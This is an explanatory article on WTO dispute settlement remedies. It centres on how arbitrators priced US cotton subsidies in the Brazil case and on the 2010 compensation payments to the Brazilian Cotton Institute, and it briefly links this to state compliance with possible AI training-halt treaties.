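# Paying Compensation Instead of Complying with WTO Rulings: the Cotton and Gambling Cases and What They Mean for AI Halt Agreements

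## What must a state do after losing a WTO case?

The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers agreements in which its members promise to limit tariffs, subsidies and other barriers to trade, and to protect one another's intellectual property. A member that believes another has broken these promises can bring a case. If it wins, the loser must bring the law or programme at issue (the "measure") into line with the rules. Most losers do this or reach a settlement. A few have instead paid the winner, or given it something else of value, and kept all or part of the measure. The United States did this after losing a case over its cotton subsidies, paying about $800 million to a Brazilian cotton fund between 2010 and 2014. In a case over online gambling, Antigua won the right to suspend its protection of American intellectual property but has never used it. The same choice between paying and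 complying could arise under a treaty that required states to halt the training of dangerous AI systems.

The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* sets out the procedure. Lawyers usually call it the Dispute Settlement Understanding (DSU). The Dispute Settlement Body (DSB), a meeting of all WTO members, administers it. The two governments first consult, normally for 60 days. If consultations fail, three panellists hear the case and write a report. Either side can then appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal that should have seven members, three of whom hear each case.

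### From the ruling to the deadline

Under Article 19.1 of the DSU, a panel that finds a breach must recommend that the loser bring its measure into conformity with the agreement. The panel may also suggest how to do so, but it does not award damages. Vidigal (2022), in *Remedies and Compliance*, describes the duty to conform as the loser's only obligation at this stage.

The recommendation takes legal effect when the DSB adopts the report, which is almost automatic. The DSB must adopt a panel report within 60 days of its circulation unless a party appeals or the members decide by consensus to reject it, a rule lawyers call "reverse consensus". The winner can prevent that consensus by objecting, so the loser cannot stop adoption by voting against it. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which preceded the WTO, a losing state could veto the report against it. Brewster's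 2011 article *The Remedy Gap* found that the DSB adopted every Appellate Body report in the system's first fifteen years.

The losing state must tell the WTO's Dispute Settlement Body (DSB) what it intends to do within 30 days of the ruling's adoption. If it cannot comply at once, Article 21.3 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding (DSU) gives it a "reasonable period of time". An arbitrator sets the length if the parties cannot agree on one. The guideline maximum for the arbitrator is 15 months from adoption, but circumstances can shorten or lengthen that. The DSB then keeps the case on its agenda, and the losing state files written status reports until the members consider the issue resolved. Reporting can continue for a very long time. In November 2026 the United States was still reporting on dispute number 184, at a meeting where the newest complaint was number 646.

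The losing state often claims to have complied when the winner thinks it has not. Under Article 21.5, that disagreement goes to a compliance panel, made up if possible of the same three people who heard the original case. The panel has 90 days to report. A state can claim compliance after doing very little. In the gambling case, according to Brewster, the United States based its claim on a Justice Department letter that repeated the position it had already argued in the litigation.

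### Compensation

If the deadline is approaching and the measure is still in breach, the winner can ask for talks on compensation. The loser must then negotiate but need not agree to anything. Under Article 22.1 of the DSU, compensation is voluntary, temporary and less preferred than full compliance. Under Article 3.7, states should use it only when immediate withdrawal of the measure is impracticable, and only until the measure is withdrawn.

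In domestic law, compensation means money for a loss, but in the WTO it normally means a trade concession, in which the loser lowers a tariff on some other product that the winner exports. Article 22.1 also requires compensation to be consistent with the WTO agreements, which generally oblige a state that cuts a tariff for one member to cut it for all. The loser therefore gives up more than the winner gains, which may be one reason why states seldom offer compensation. Article 22 does not mention cash. A cash payment is unusual but not clearly excluded, and Vidigal treats WTO compensation as any settlement that both sides accept, even one that benefits industries the breach did not affect.

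States can also settle outright. Article 3.6 of the DSU requires them to notify the DSB of any "mutually agreed solution", and any other member may raise points about it there. Under Article 3.5, the solution must be consistent with the WTO agreements and leave other members' benefits intact. Lawyers disagree about whether these provisions let a state pay compensation and permanently keep a measure that was ruled against. The DSU expressly accepts compensation as a final settlement in one situation, under Article 26, where a state's measure has broken no rule but has still deprived another member of benefits it could expect.

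### Retaliation

If the parties have not agreed on compensation within 20 days of the deadline, Article 22.2 lets the winner ask the DSB for permission to retaliate. Retaliation means the winner stops honouring some of its own obligations toward the loser, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's exports. The loser pays the winner no money, and the higher tariffs also hurt the winner's own importers and consumers.

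Under Article 22.3, the winning state should first retaliate in the sector where the breach occurred (all goods count as one sector). If that is not practicable or effective, it may retaliate in another sector under the same agreement. If that will not work either, and the circumstances are serious enough, it may suspend obligations under a different agreement. This last step, called cross-retaliation, is how a dispute about gambling services could lead to a right to suspend intellectual property obligations.

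Article 22.4 of the DSU limits retaliation to a level equivalent to the "nullification or impairment", meaning the treaty benefits that the breach takes from the winner. If the loser objects to the proposed amount, the question goes to arbitration under Article 22.6, again by the original panel where possible. The arbitrators must finish within 60 days after the compliance deadline, and the winner may not retaliate while they work. Their decision is final. The DSB then grants permission to retaliate by reverse consensus, so the loser cannot block this step either.

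The timetable has a flaw that trade lawyers call the sequencing problem. Article 22.6 requires the DSB to authorize retaliation within 30 days of the deadline, but a compliance panel has 90 days to decide whether the losing state is still in breach. When Brewster wrote, members had been negotiating a fix for more than a decade without success.

The case stays open after retaliation begins. Under Article 22.8, the winner must stop retaliating when the loser removes the measure or provides a solution to the winner's loss of benefits, or when the two agree on a mutually satisfactory solution. The DSB keeps supervising in the meantime, including where the loser has provided compensation but has not carried out the ruling.

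Few disputes reach the retaliation stage. Vidigal counts 535 requests for consultations, 205 original panel reports and 14 disputes that went to arbitration over retaliation by the end of 2019. He infers that more than 90 per cent of disputes ended satisfactorily, through compliance or settlement. That may be too high, because a small state that sees no use in retaliating might just give up. His table of authorizations up to June 2022 covers 16 disputes, with six authorizations marked as used, nine as unused and one left blank. His text puts the unused share above 70 per cent, which is more than the table supports. He thinks an authorization is useful mainly as a threat, which can lead to compliance or, as in the cotton case, to a settlement instead.

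### Harm before the deadline goes unpaid

In general international law, a state that breaks an obligation must stop and repair the damage. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in the Chorzów Factory case that reparation should, as far as possible, wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act. Under WTO rules, the state only has to stop. Suppose a subsidy costs foreign growers $100 million a year, the litigation and the period for compliance together take four years, and the loser withdraws the subsidy on the last permitted day. The growers have lost $400 million, and their government may not retaliate for any of it.

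Arbitrators have applied the limit fairly consistently. When Ecuador sought to retaliate over the European Communities' banana import rules, the arbitrators counted only the injury that followed the failure to comply. Brewster identifies a single ruling that gave a retroactive remedy, a 2000 panel report on a one-time Australian subsidy to a maker of automotive leather, and WTO members generally criticized it. She also argues that the text does not require the limit, because a rule that retaliation must be equivalent to the winner's loss could cover past losses too, as long as the right to retaliate still ended when the loser complied.

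The limit matters because cases are slow. Brewster found that appealed cases from 2005 to 2009 took an average of 24.9 months from the establishment of the panel to the adoption of the ruling, although the DSU envisages 12. Appealed compliance cases took another 16.2 months on average. With the 15-month guideline for compliance in between, the total is more than four and a half years before arbitrators set the amount of retaliation. The averages are based on only 13 and 11 cases, respectively, but some disputes have taken longer. The cotton case, during which Brewster worked at the US Trade Representative's office, took six and a half years from the composition of the panel to the authorization of retaliation.

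Brewster calls the result a de facto escape clause. The WTO has an official one, the Safeguards Agreement, which lets a state protect an industry for up to four years, but only if it shows that rising imports are causing or threatening serious injury. A state that simply breaks the rules and litigates can get a similar period of protection without meeting that test. This also distorts bargaining, because a state that can keep its measure for years without penalty has little reason to settle early unless the other side makes it worthwhile. Brewster does not claim that states routinely litigate for delay, and some cases are slow because they are complicated. Vidigal adds that complainants themselves often agree to delays, because they want the other state to change its conduct and care little about the right to retaliate itself.

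### Subsidy cases

The WTO's *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures* sets special rules for subsidies, and these rules prevail over the DSU where the two differ. It prohibits subsidies that a government makes conditional on exporting or on using domestic goods in place of imports. Other subsidies to particular firms or industries are actionable, which means a member can challenge them only if they harm its interests, for example by depressing the price its producers receive.

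| | Ordinary dispute | Prohibited subsidy | Actionable subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loser's duty | Bring the measure into conformity | Withdraw the subsidy without delay | Remove the harm or withdraw the subsidy |
| Time allowed | A reasonable period, with a guideline of at most 15 months | The period the panel specifies | Six months from adoption |
| Ceiling on retaliation | Equivalent to the winner's lost benefits | "Appropriate" countermeasures | Countermeasures "commensurate" with the degree and nature of the harm |

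"Countermeasures" is the WTO subsidy agreement's word for retaliation. The right-hand column includes an option missing from the other two: the losing state can keep an actionable subsidy if it removes the damage. Article 7.9 of the agreement allows countermeasures against an actionable subsidy only if the parties have not agreed on compensation. Article 4.10, the parallel provision for prohibited subsidies, does not mention compensation. The cotton case involved both kinds of subsidy, and the arbitrators calculated the amount of countermeasures separately for each.

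### Appeals since 2019

Much of this procedure now depends on the losing state's cooperation. Adoption and retaliation need only reverse consensus, but appointments to the Appellate Body need ordinary consensus, so a single WTO member can block them. The United States has blocked them for years, and the body has been unable to hear appeals since 2019, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). Appellate Body members serve four-year terms, so every seat is now empty. On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 WTO members that the DSB start filling the vacancies, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). It was the 102nd such proposal, and it failed like the others. The United States argues that the Appellate Body created rights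 and obligations that WTO members had never agreed to, and says it has identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

A losing state can avoid both complying and paying compensation by appealing while the vacancy lasts. Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the WTO's director-general, told reporters that a judgment appealed in this way "goes into the void". Under Article 16.4 of the DSU, the DSB may not consider a panel report for adoption until the appeal is complete, and an appeal cannot be completed while nobody can hear it. Without adoption, the reasonable period for compliance does not begin, and the winner can request retaliation under Article 22 only after that period expires. Article 23 forbids it to retaliate without permission. The subsidy agreement offers no way round this, because its deadlines also run from adoption.

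Some members have agreed not to block rulings in disputes among themselves by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body. Since 2020 a group that includes China, Brazil and the European Union has run the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), which sends appeals to arbitrators under Article 25 of the DSU. The rules on compliance and retaliation also apply to these arbitrators' awards. The WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal* reports that the MPIA has 61 members and has resolved two appeals. It also says the DSB adopted five panel reports without appeal over two years, so not every losing member blocks the ruling. In October 2026 members also discussed making panel reports final, which would prevent losing members from blocking rulings by appealing, but they have not agreed on anything yet.

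At the November meeting, Brazil requested a panel on additional American duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent on Brazilian products. The United States objected, which can only delay a panel. The United States has not joined the MPIA, so it can appeal to the empty Appellate Body if Brazil wins. Brazil would then have no authorized retaliation to bargain with, unlike in the cotton case.

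## How did arbitrators put a price on the American cotton subsidies?

Brazil's bargaining power in the cotton case came from two decisions that WTO arbitrators issued on 31 August 2009, one on the prohibited subsidies and one on the actionable subsidies. Together they let Brazil retaliate by up to $294.7 million a year, based on 2006 figures. When Brazil applied the arbitrators' formula to 2008 figures, the total rose to $829.3 million. Brazil had asked for about $2.5 billion, and the American calculations implied about $30 million. Most of the gap between Brazil's request and the $294.7 million arose because the arbitrators counted only Brazil's own losses, although the subsidies had hurt cotton growers in many countries.

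### The programmes and the rulings

When Brazil brought the case in 2002, the United States was the world's largest cotton exporter and subsidized its growers heavily. *Brazil’s WTO Case Against the U.S. Cotton Program*, a 2011 Congressional Research Service report, shows that subsidies averaged $3.4 billion a year from 2000 to 2010, while the crop's value averaged $4.3 billion. In the 2002 fiscal year, the subsidies ($5.1 billion) exceeded the value of the crop ($2.9 billion).

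Two of the programmes paid growers more when the market price fell. Marketing loans in effect guaranteed a minimum price, which the 2008 farm bill set at 52 cents a pound. Growers also received counter-cyclical payments when the price was far enough below a higher target, which the same bill set at 71 cents. Growers who could count on this money had a reason to plant more than the market price justified, and the extra cotton pushed the world price down.

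A third programme, Step 2, paid exporters and American textile mills to buy American cotton when it cost more than foreign cotton. Under the fourth, GSM-102, the government guaranteed loans of up to three years to foreign buyers of American farm goods, including cotton. The guarantee typically covered 98 per cent of the principal, and the exporter paid a fee that American law capped at 1 per cent of the guaranteed value. Brazil also challenged two related guarantee schemes, GSM-103 and the Supplier Credit Guarantee Program.

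The panel first had to decide whether it could hear the complaint about domestic support. Until January 2004, a "peace clause" in the WTO's Agreement on Agriculture protected farm subsidies from challenge if support for the product stayed at or below its 1992 level. American support for cotton averaged $3.28 billion a year from 1999 to 2002, up from $2.0 billion in 1992, so the clause did not protect it.

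The panel ruled in September 2004, and the Appellate Body upheld most of its findings in March 2005. The panel found that Step 2 was a prohibited subsidy on two grounds, because exporters received it for exporting and mills received it for choosing American cotton over imports. The credit guarantees were prohibited export subsidies because the fees were too low to cover the programmes' long-term costs and losses. Marketing loans, counter-cyclical payments, Step 2 and an older programme called market loss assistance were actionable because they had caused "significant price suppression" on the world market between 1999 and 2002. The panel did not extend this finding to direct payments, which growers received whatever the price, because it considered their link to planting decisions too weak.

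The United States had until 1 July 2005 to withdraw the prohibited subsidies and until 21 September 2005 to deal with the actionable ones. It acted slowly on the prohibited subsidies. On the first deadline, the Department of Agriculture introduced guarantee fees that varied with risk and stopped taking applications for GSM-103. Congress ended Step 2 on 1 August 2006, thirteen months late. In the 2008 farm bill, it abolished GSM-103 and the supplier scheme and lifted the cap on GSM-102 fees. Marketing loans and counter-cyclical payments continued much as before.

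Brazil asked for a compliance panel in August 2006. The panel reported in December 2007 that marketing loans and counter-cyclical payments were still suppressing the world price and that GSM-102 was still an export subsidy. The Appellate Body agreed in June 2008. According to the US Trade Representative's history of the case, *Subsidies on Upland Cotton*, the Appellate Body found that the panel had used inconsistent logic to dismiss American data on what the guarantees had cost, but upheld the result because GSM-102 was not designed to cover its long-term costs. The United States continued to argue in the arbitration that GSM-102 cost the government nothing.

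### From the cotton price to $147.3 million

For marketing loans and counter-cyclical payments, the arbitrators had to find a sum "commensurate" with the harm that the panels had established, which was a lower world price for cotton. They relied on a simulation model of the world cotton market. The model took the 2005 marketing year, removed the two programmes and estimated what would have happened. American growers would have produced less, the world price would have risen, and growers elsewhere would have earned more per pound and planted more. The law firm White & Case, in a note on the decisions, gives the estimated price rise as 9.38 per cent. (The Congressional Research Service has 9.38 cents a pound, which looks like a slip.)

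The arbitrators then turned the price change into a loss, following Brazil's method. Let P be the world price with the subsidies and Q the amount that growers outside the United States produced at that price. Let P′ and Q′ be the price and output without the subsidies. The growers lost money in two ways:

- They earned less on the cotton they did grow. This loss is (P′ − P) × Q, and the arbitrators put it at $2.384 billion.
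- They grew less cotton than they would have at the higher price. The value of the missing cotton is P′ × (Q′ − Q), which came to $521.5 million.

The sum is P′Q′ − PQ, the total fall in the growers' sales revenue, and it came to $2.905 billion.

Lost revenue is a generous measure of harm. A farmer who plants less cotton also spends less on seed, labour and land, and can use those resources for another crop, so an economist would normally count only the lost profit. The arbitrators acknowledged this but accepted lost revenue because the subsidy agreement lists "lost sales" among the kinds of harm it covers. If the supply curve is a straight line, about $500 million of the $2.905 billion was offset by costs that growers saved, and Brazil's award would have been roughly $122 million instead of $147.3 million if it had been based on lost profit.

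The two governments argued harder about elasticities, the numbers in the model that describe how strongly growers and buyers react to a change in price. A supply elasticity of 0.2, for example, means that a 10 per cent rise in price raises output by 2 per cent. Elasticities are low in the short run, when farmers are limited to the land and machinery they have, and higher in the long run, when they can add more.

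The United States wanted to use long-run supply elasticities for foreign growers. If those growers could expand easily, their extra cotton would replace much of what American farmers stopped producing, the world price would rise less, and the estimated harm would be smaller. Brazil wanted short-run values and won, partly because the United States had the burden of showing that Brazil's method was wrong. The arbitrators thought it plausible that markets would take time to adjust, so foreign growers would keep suffering for a while after the subsidies stopped. The two loss figures imply a supply elasticity of about 0.2 for growers outside the United States, which is low. Choosing short-run values is questionable, since American support for cotton had lasted for years and the award would also apply year after year.

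The arbitrators rejected two other American arguments. The United States argued that only the part of the price effect above the level of "significance" should count. The arbitrators answered that significance determines whether there is a breach, and that once there is one, the whole effect counts as harm. The United States also argued that the 2002 farm bill, which had authorized the payments, had expired. Congress had re-enacted essentially the same programmes in the 2008 bill, and the arbitrators did not accept that the new statute removed the breach.

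Brazil estimated the harm to all growers outside the United States at $3.335 billion, about 15 per cent above the arbitrators' figure of $2.905 billion. It requested only $1.037 billion, but argued that its award should be based on the worldwide harm because the breach consisted of price suppression on the world market. The arbitrators held instead that the countermeasures had to match the effect on Brazil, which grew 5.1 per cent of the cotton produced outside the United States. That share of $2.905 billion is $147.3 million, allowing for rounding. The award gave nothing to the governments of other countries, whose growers had suffered the remaining 95 per cent of the harm.

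This departed from an earlier dispute over American tax breaks for exporters, in which arbitrators had let the European Communities retaliate for the full value of the subsidy, with no deduction for harm to other states. Critics had pointed out that if every injured state did the same, the combined retaliation could be many times the harm.

The $147.3 million was a fixed annual amount. The National Cotton Council's *Cotton's Week* (2009), an American cotton industry newsletter, objected that it was based almost entirely on 2005, when American production peaked, and that production had since fallen by 45 per cent. USTR's *Oral Statement of the United States* (2009) had already told the arbitrators in March that the market had changed dramatically. The industry had a point, because total federal spending on cotton fell from $4.9 billion in fiscal year 2006 to $1.6 billion in 2008, though it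 was back to $3.1 billion in 2009. But a fixed sum also protected the United States, because Brazil's entitlement would not grow if the subsidies did.

### GSM-102 and the variable amount

Under the looser test for prohibited subsidies, countermeasures must be "appropriate", and a footnote adds that they should not be disproportionate. In three earlier cases, arbitrators had based the amount simply on the value of the subsidy. The United States wanted to keep that approach but measure the subsidy by its net cost to the American government, which it said had been zero since 2005. Brazil wanted to add the worldwide exports that the guarantees had generated for American farmers.

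The arbitrators rejected the American method of calculation because WTO law normally values a subsidy by what the recipient gains. A guarantee scheme can break even for the government and still give a buyer cheaper credit than any private lender would offer. The arbitrators also doubted that the amount of a subsidy alone indicates much about the damage to trade. A small subsidy may win a large sale that would otherwise have gone to a competitor.

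They ended up with an adjusted version of Brazil's approach, built from three components for the 2006 fiscal year:

- The interest-rate subsidy was the gap between the guaranteed credit and the market price of credit for the same borrower. The arbitrators treated it as a rough measure of the pressure on competitors' prices. It came to $25.3 million, where Brazil had claimed $237.4 million.
- "Full additionality" meant sales to buyers who could not have borrowed without the guarantee. It came to $80.8 million, against a claim of $855 million.
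- "Marginal additionality" meant extra sales to creditworthy buyers, who could have borrowed anyway but bought more because credit was cheaper. It came to $41.3 million, against a claim of $62.3 million.

The total was $147.4 million. It is close to the award for the cotton programmes only by coincidence, since the two calculations share nothing but the limit to Brazil's own losses. To reach this total, the arbitrators multiplied the effects in export markets by Brazil's share of world exports of the products concerned, which was 11.7 per cent in 2006, and added the effects in Brazil's home market. Brazil's export share explains most of the reduction from its full claim of $1.155 billion, since 11.7 per cent of that claim is about $135 million. The arbitrators also reworked the individual components, so this figure does not exactly match the total.

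The arbitrators admitted that these measures were crude and might overstate the harm. For instance, they counted every additional American sale as one lost by another exporter, which is doubtful when the buyer could not have paid that exporter without a guarantee. They considered the crude measures acceptable because "appropriate" does not require precision.

They also accepted Brazil's request to recalculate the GSM-102 amount each year, using the volume of guarantees for which exporters had applied in the most recent complete fiscal year. That volume could change quickly, and the amount of retaliation allowed to Brazil would change with it. The products covered included rice, pork and poultry as well as cotton. Half of the 2006 award in the cotton dispute came from this general export credit programme, and that share soon grew.

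### The claims that failed

Brazil also asked for a one-time $350 million for the Step 2 payments that the United States had made between the July 2005 deadline and the end of the programme, but it got nothing. The compliance panel had made no finding on Step 2, which no longer existed when the panel was set up, and the arbitrators saw no basis for retaliating against a breach that had ended. WTO remedies do not cover harm done before the deadline. After this decision, a state could also overrun the deadline by a year without penalty, provided it ended the programme before the winner obtained permission to retaliate.

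| | Brazil asked for | The United States argued for | The arbitrators allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | $350 million, once | Nothing, as the programme had ended | Nothing |
| GSM-102 (2006) | $1.155 billion | At most the net cost to the government, which it put at zero | $147.4 million, recalculated each year |
| Marketing loans and counter-cyclical payments | $1.037 billion a year | $30.4 million a year (its average estimate for 2005–07) | $147.3 million a year, fixed |
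| Retaliation against services and intellectual property | Permission to use it | No permission | Only for sums above a yearly threshold |

Brazil's requests add up to $2.54 billion. Some accounts give $2.681 billion, because Brazil had at first valued the GSM-102 part at $1.294 billion.

Brazil also argued for a larger sum on the grounds that retaliation is supposed to make the losing state comply, so the arbitrators should set the level high enough to do that. The arbitrators refused. Article 7.9 of the subsidy agreement mentions only the adverse effects of the subsidy, and they said they had no power to adjust the amount for a "superadded objective of inducing compliance". In the GSM-102 decision they agreed that countermeasures are meant to induce compliance, but they still tied the amount to the harm.

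As a result, the award did not reflect what the subsidies were worth to American growers or what it would take to make Congress give them up. The $147.3 million equalled about 3 per cent of federal spending on cotton in the 2006 fiscal year. Retaliation could change American policy only by hurting other industries that could put pressure on Washington, so what Brazil could retaliate against mattered nearly as much as the amount.

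### The threshold for cross-retaliation

Brazil wanted to suspend American patents and copyrights, as well as its own commitments on trade in services. It argued that higher tariffs on American goods would hurt Brazil more than the United States, and that retaliation in goods alone therefore failed the DSU's "practicable or effective" test.

The DSU leaves this judgement in the first place to the complaining state, so the arbitrators asked only whether Brazil could plausibly have reached its conclusion. They took "practicable" to mean that enough trade was available to retaliate against, and they accepted that retaliation might be ineffective if it did more harm to Brazil than to the United States. But Brazil could not retaliate through intellectual property just because that would work better than tariffs. White & Case saw this as a retreat from a 2000 decision in which arbitrators let Ecuador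 consider which kind of retaliation would harm it least.

Brazil imported $18.7 billion of American goods in the year the arbitrators examined, more than sixty times the $294.7 million at stake, but the arbitrators let it exclude most of this trade. Brazil could first exclude capital goods, intermediate goods and other essential inputs, because its firms might not find other suppliers. It could also exclude books and automotive products. For other important consumer goods, such as food and medicine, the arbitrators presumed that replacements would be hard to find if the United States supplied more than 20 per cent of Brazil's imports in a category. This left $409.7 million of consumer goods against which Brazil could reasonably retaliate.

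The 20 per cent figure has no basis in the DSU, and White & Case complained that the arbitrators never explained it. The firm considered the whole approach too restrictive for complaining states. In another respect, though, the method favoured Brazil, because it excluded about 98 per cent of imports from the United States on the assumption that practically no American machine or industrial input had a substitute.

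Brazil could not cross-retaliate on the 2006 figures, because its total entitlement of $294.7 million was less than $409.7 million. But the GSM-102 amount might rise, so the arbitrators made $409.7 million a threshold. In any year when Brazil's total entitlement exceeded it, Brazil could retaliate in services and intellectual property for the excess. The arbitrators accepted that circumstances would then be serious enough to justify this, because the subsidies distorted trade heavily and gave American producers a lasting advantage.

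Each year, the threshold changed by the same percentage as Brazil's total imports from the United States. Raja (2009), in *Brazil can retaliate to tune of $294.7 million against US, says WTO*, explains that the starting figure came from 2007 import data and that later comparisons had to use matching years. The entitlement for the 2008 fiscal year, which ended that September, had to be compared with the threshold for calendar 2008.

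### How the total reached $829.3 million

The DSB authorized retaliation on 19 November 2009, and on 21 December Brazil announced the amounts the formulas gave for 2008. The amount for the cotton programmes was still $147.3 million. The amount for GSM-102 credit guarantees had risen from $147.4 million to $682 million because exporters were using them far more than in 2006, which brought the total to $829.3 million.

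The threshold had also risen, to $561 million, which implies that Brazil's imports from the United States had grown by about 37 per cent in a year. Subtracting it from the total left Brazil $268.3 million to use against services and intellectual property. Without the adjustment for trade growth, Brazil would have had about $420 million. USTR puts the goods portion at $591 million, but only $561 million is consistent with the total and the $268.3 million. Schnepf (2010), in an earlier edition of *Brazil’s WTO Case Against the U.S. Cotton Program*, reports that Brazil drew up a preliminary list of 222 American products for the goods portion, with duties of up to 100 per cent.

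Brazil's right to retaliate against American patents and copyrights thus depended on how many loans the American government chose to guarantee. White & Case pointed this out in September 2009 and suggested that the United States could keep the programme small enough that Brazil would never reach the threshold. In the settlement that followed, the United States paid into a Brazilian cotton fund and agreed to change the programme. It agreed in 2010 to raise GSM-102 fees as use of the programme increased, and in 2014 to limit guarantees to 18 months. Higher fees reduce the subsidy in each loan and make the guarantees less attractive to exporters. Both effects lower the sum that the formula produces, and the United States could achieve them without changing its payments to cotton growers.

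## What did the United States pay Brazil for, and did the subsidies end?

Between June 2010 and October 2014, the United States paid $805.5 million to the Brazilian Cotton Institute, which Brazil created to receive the money. In return, Brazil first postponed its retaliation and then gave it up permanently. Congress ended the counter-cyclical payments to cotton growers in 2014, more than eight years after the WTO deadline. It kept marketing loans but lowered their rate, and in 2018 it gave growers a new payment that works much like the counter-cyclical payments.

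### Brazil's plans for retaliation

Brazil had its authorization by November 2009 and spent the next four months choosing which goods to target. On 8 March 2010 it announced a final list of American goods that would face higher tariffs from 7 April. According to USTR's *U.S., Brazil Agree on Memorandum of Understanding As Part of Path Forward* (2010), the list included cars, pharmaceuticals, medical equipment, electronics, textiles, wheat, fruit and nuts, and cotton. Brazil could tax any American goods, and a tariff on cars would give a large industry a reason to care about cotton subsidies.

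The Congressional Research Service values the list at $561 million in one place and $591 million in another. The first figure is the threshold for cross-retaliation. The second is probably what Brazil chose. *Brazil Agrees to Suspend Retaliation in U.S. Cotton Dispute* (2010), by the law firm Barnes Richardson, puts the remainder for intellectual property and services at $238 million, which added to $591 million gives the full $829 million. Brazil therefore seems to have planned slightly less cross-retaliation than the $268.3 million it was allowed.

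A week after the goods list, Brazil published a preliminary list of intellectual property measures. It proposed to suspend American patents on pharmaceuticals, chemicals and biotechnology, and to restrict copyrights in music and audiovisual works. The public had 20 days to comment, and hearings would follow. Suspending a drug patent would hurt the American company but help Brazilian patients, because local firms could make the drug without the owner's permission, whereas a tariff raises prices for Brazilian buyers. The intellectual property measures were less advanced than the tariffs, and Brazil had still not made a final decision on them in June.

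Business groups in both countries wanted a settlement. The US Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers urged Washington to prevent the retaliation, and Brazilian manufacturers feared higher prices for American inputs. Some observers expected the United States to respond to retaliation by withdrawing the tariff preferences it gave Brazil as a developing country, which covered more than $2.5 billion of trade.

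The World Bank economist Baffes (2010), in *Learning from the “Cotton Problem”*, thought the threat to intellectual property and services most likely brought the United States to an agreement. That is plausible, but he gives no direct evidence, and the tariffs covered more than twice as much trade and were only days away.

### The memorandum and the Framework of 2010

Brazil had indicated that it could wait for Congress if the United States promised a reform bill and paid compensation in the meantime. Some Brazilian leaders suggested American investment in cotton research, or larger American imports of beef, orange juice and ethanol. Officials met on 1 April. Brazil postponed the tariffs on 5 April, two days before they were due, and the two governments signed a memorandum on 20 April.

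Under the memorandum, the United States would pay $12.275 million a month, or $147.3 million a year, for "technical assistance and capacity building" in Brazil's cotton sector. The payments would end when Congress passed the next farm bill or the two governments settled the dispute, whichever came first. The United States could also stop paying if Brazil retaliated.

The Institute could spend the money on activities such as pest control, capital equipment and the promotion of cotton, but not on direct subsidies for Brazilian cotton production. According to Brazzil's *Africa Wants to Share Money Brazil Will Get from US*, the growers' leader Haroldo Cunha complained during the talks that American negotiators wanted the money to go to American research institutions. The 2010 memorandum excluded research altogether, and the 2014 one allowed it only with an American partner.

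The annual payment equals the fixed part of the arbitrators' award, $147.3 million a year for marketing loans and counter-cyclical payments. USTR's release of 20 April gives both figures without connecting them. WATTAgNet's *U.S. to Provide Boost For Brazilian Cotton; Cancels Current GSM-102 Program*, a trade press report, states that the payment represents the retaliation the WTO had authorized over those two programmes. It does not explain how the negotiators settled on the figure, but a match to the nearest $100,000 is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

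On that reading, the United States paid for the part of the award that depended on Congress. Marketing loans and counter-cyclical payments were written into the farm bill, and the next bill was not due until 2012. The remaining $682 million was for GSM-102, whose fees the Department of Agriculture could change by itself. The department cancelled the unused guarantees for that fiscal year and offered them again under a new fee schedule on 20 April.

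The fixed monthly payment, which reflected conditions in 2005, may have overpaid Brazil for the years it covered. By 2010 the market price of cotton had risen above the levels that triggered the two programmes, so they would have paid growers little and depressed the world price less.

The United States also agreed to propose a rule recognizing the Brazilian state of Santa Catarina as free of foot-and-mouth disease and several other animal diseases, which would make it easier to export pork from there. It issued the final rule in November 2010. Its promised assessment of whether fresh beef could safely come from other parts of Brazil went more slowly. The United States had announced a rule on 14 more states for the end of January 2011, and in April Brazilian officials asked why it had not appeared.

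Brazil did not treat any of this as compliance. Its foreign minister, Celso Amorim, said that any arrangement short of full implementation would "by definition be temporary". The April memorandum postponed the tariffs for only 60 days, during which the two governments negotiated a second agreement, the Framework for a Mutually Agreed Solution to the Cotton Dispute. Brazil's ministers approved it on 17 June, four days before the tariffs were due to start. USTR stated in *U.S., Brazil Agree on Framework Regarding WTO Cotton Dispute* (2010) that the framework was not a permanent solution.

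The Framework did little about the cotton programmes. The governments would meet every three months to discuss a future annual limit on trade-distorting cotton support. The limit would be "significantly lower" than the 1999 to 2005 average of about $3.6 billion a year, but even a limit well below that average could have allowed more than the United States spent in 2008 or 2010.

On GSM-102 the terms were much more exact. The United States would try to reduce the average length of the guaranteed loans from about 20.5 months to 16 by the end of 2012. It would also make up to $2.7 billion of guarantees available every six months and raise its fees if exporters used too many of them:

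- If use in a six-month period exceeded $1.3 billion, fees would rise by at least 11 per cent.
- If use stayed at or below $1.3 billion but then exceeded $1.5 billion in the next period, fees would rise by at least 15 per cent.
- If use fell below $0.8 billion, the United States could reverse half of the latest increase.

These rules had an effect within a year. At the first review, in October 2010, exporters had applied for $1.39 billion of guarantees, but cancellations brought actual use to just under $1.3 billion, so fees did not have to rise. But the average loan was still too long, so the United States raised fees in February 2011. At the second review, use was $1.54 billion, which triggered the 15 per cent increase, and the department raised fees most for longer loans.

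Another change in 2010 reduced Brazil's bargaining power more than it reduced the subsidy. The Department of Agriculture stopped Brazilian banks from using the guarantees and stopped other banks from using them to finance sales to Brazil. The arbitrators' formula gave heavy weight to guaranteed sales in Brazil's home market, so ending those sales reduced the amount by which Brazil could retaliate. The Congressional Research Service noted in October 2014 that this amount fell even though total use of GSM-102 had grown since 2008. Brazilian farmers benefited because they no longer faced subsidized American competition at home, but exporters in other countries got no such relief.

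### Payments, votes in Congress and the halt of 2013

The first payment, in June 2010, was $34.3 million. This was 2.8 monthly instalments, matching almost exactly the number of months from 7 April, when the tariffs would have begun, to the end of June. Monthly payments of $12.275 million followed from July. The department took the money from the Commodity Credit Corporation, the government body that finances American farm programmes, so it did not need a separate vote in Congress.

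The Institute's board had six members. Three came from the cotton industry, including one from the national growers' association, Abrapa, and three came from the ministries of foreign affairs, of agriculture, and of development, industry and trade. Cunha, a former president of Abrapa, became the Institute's first executive director. So the industry had half the votes on how to spend money meant for it, within the list of uses the two governments had negotiated.

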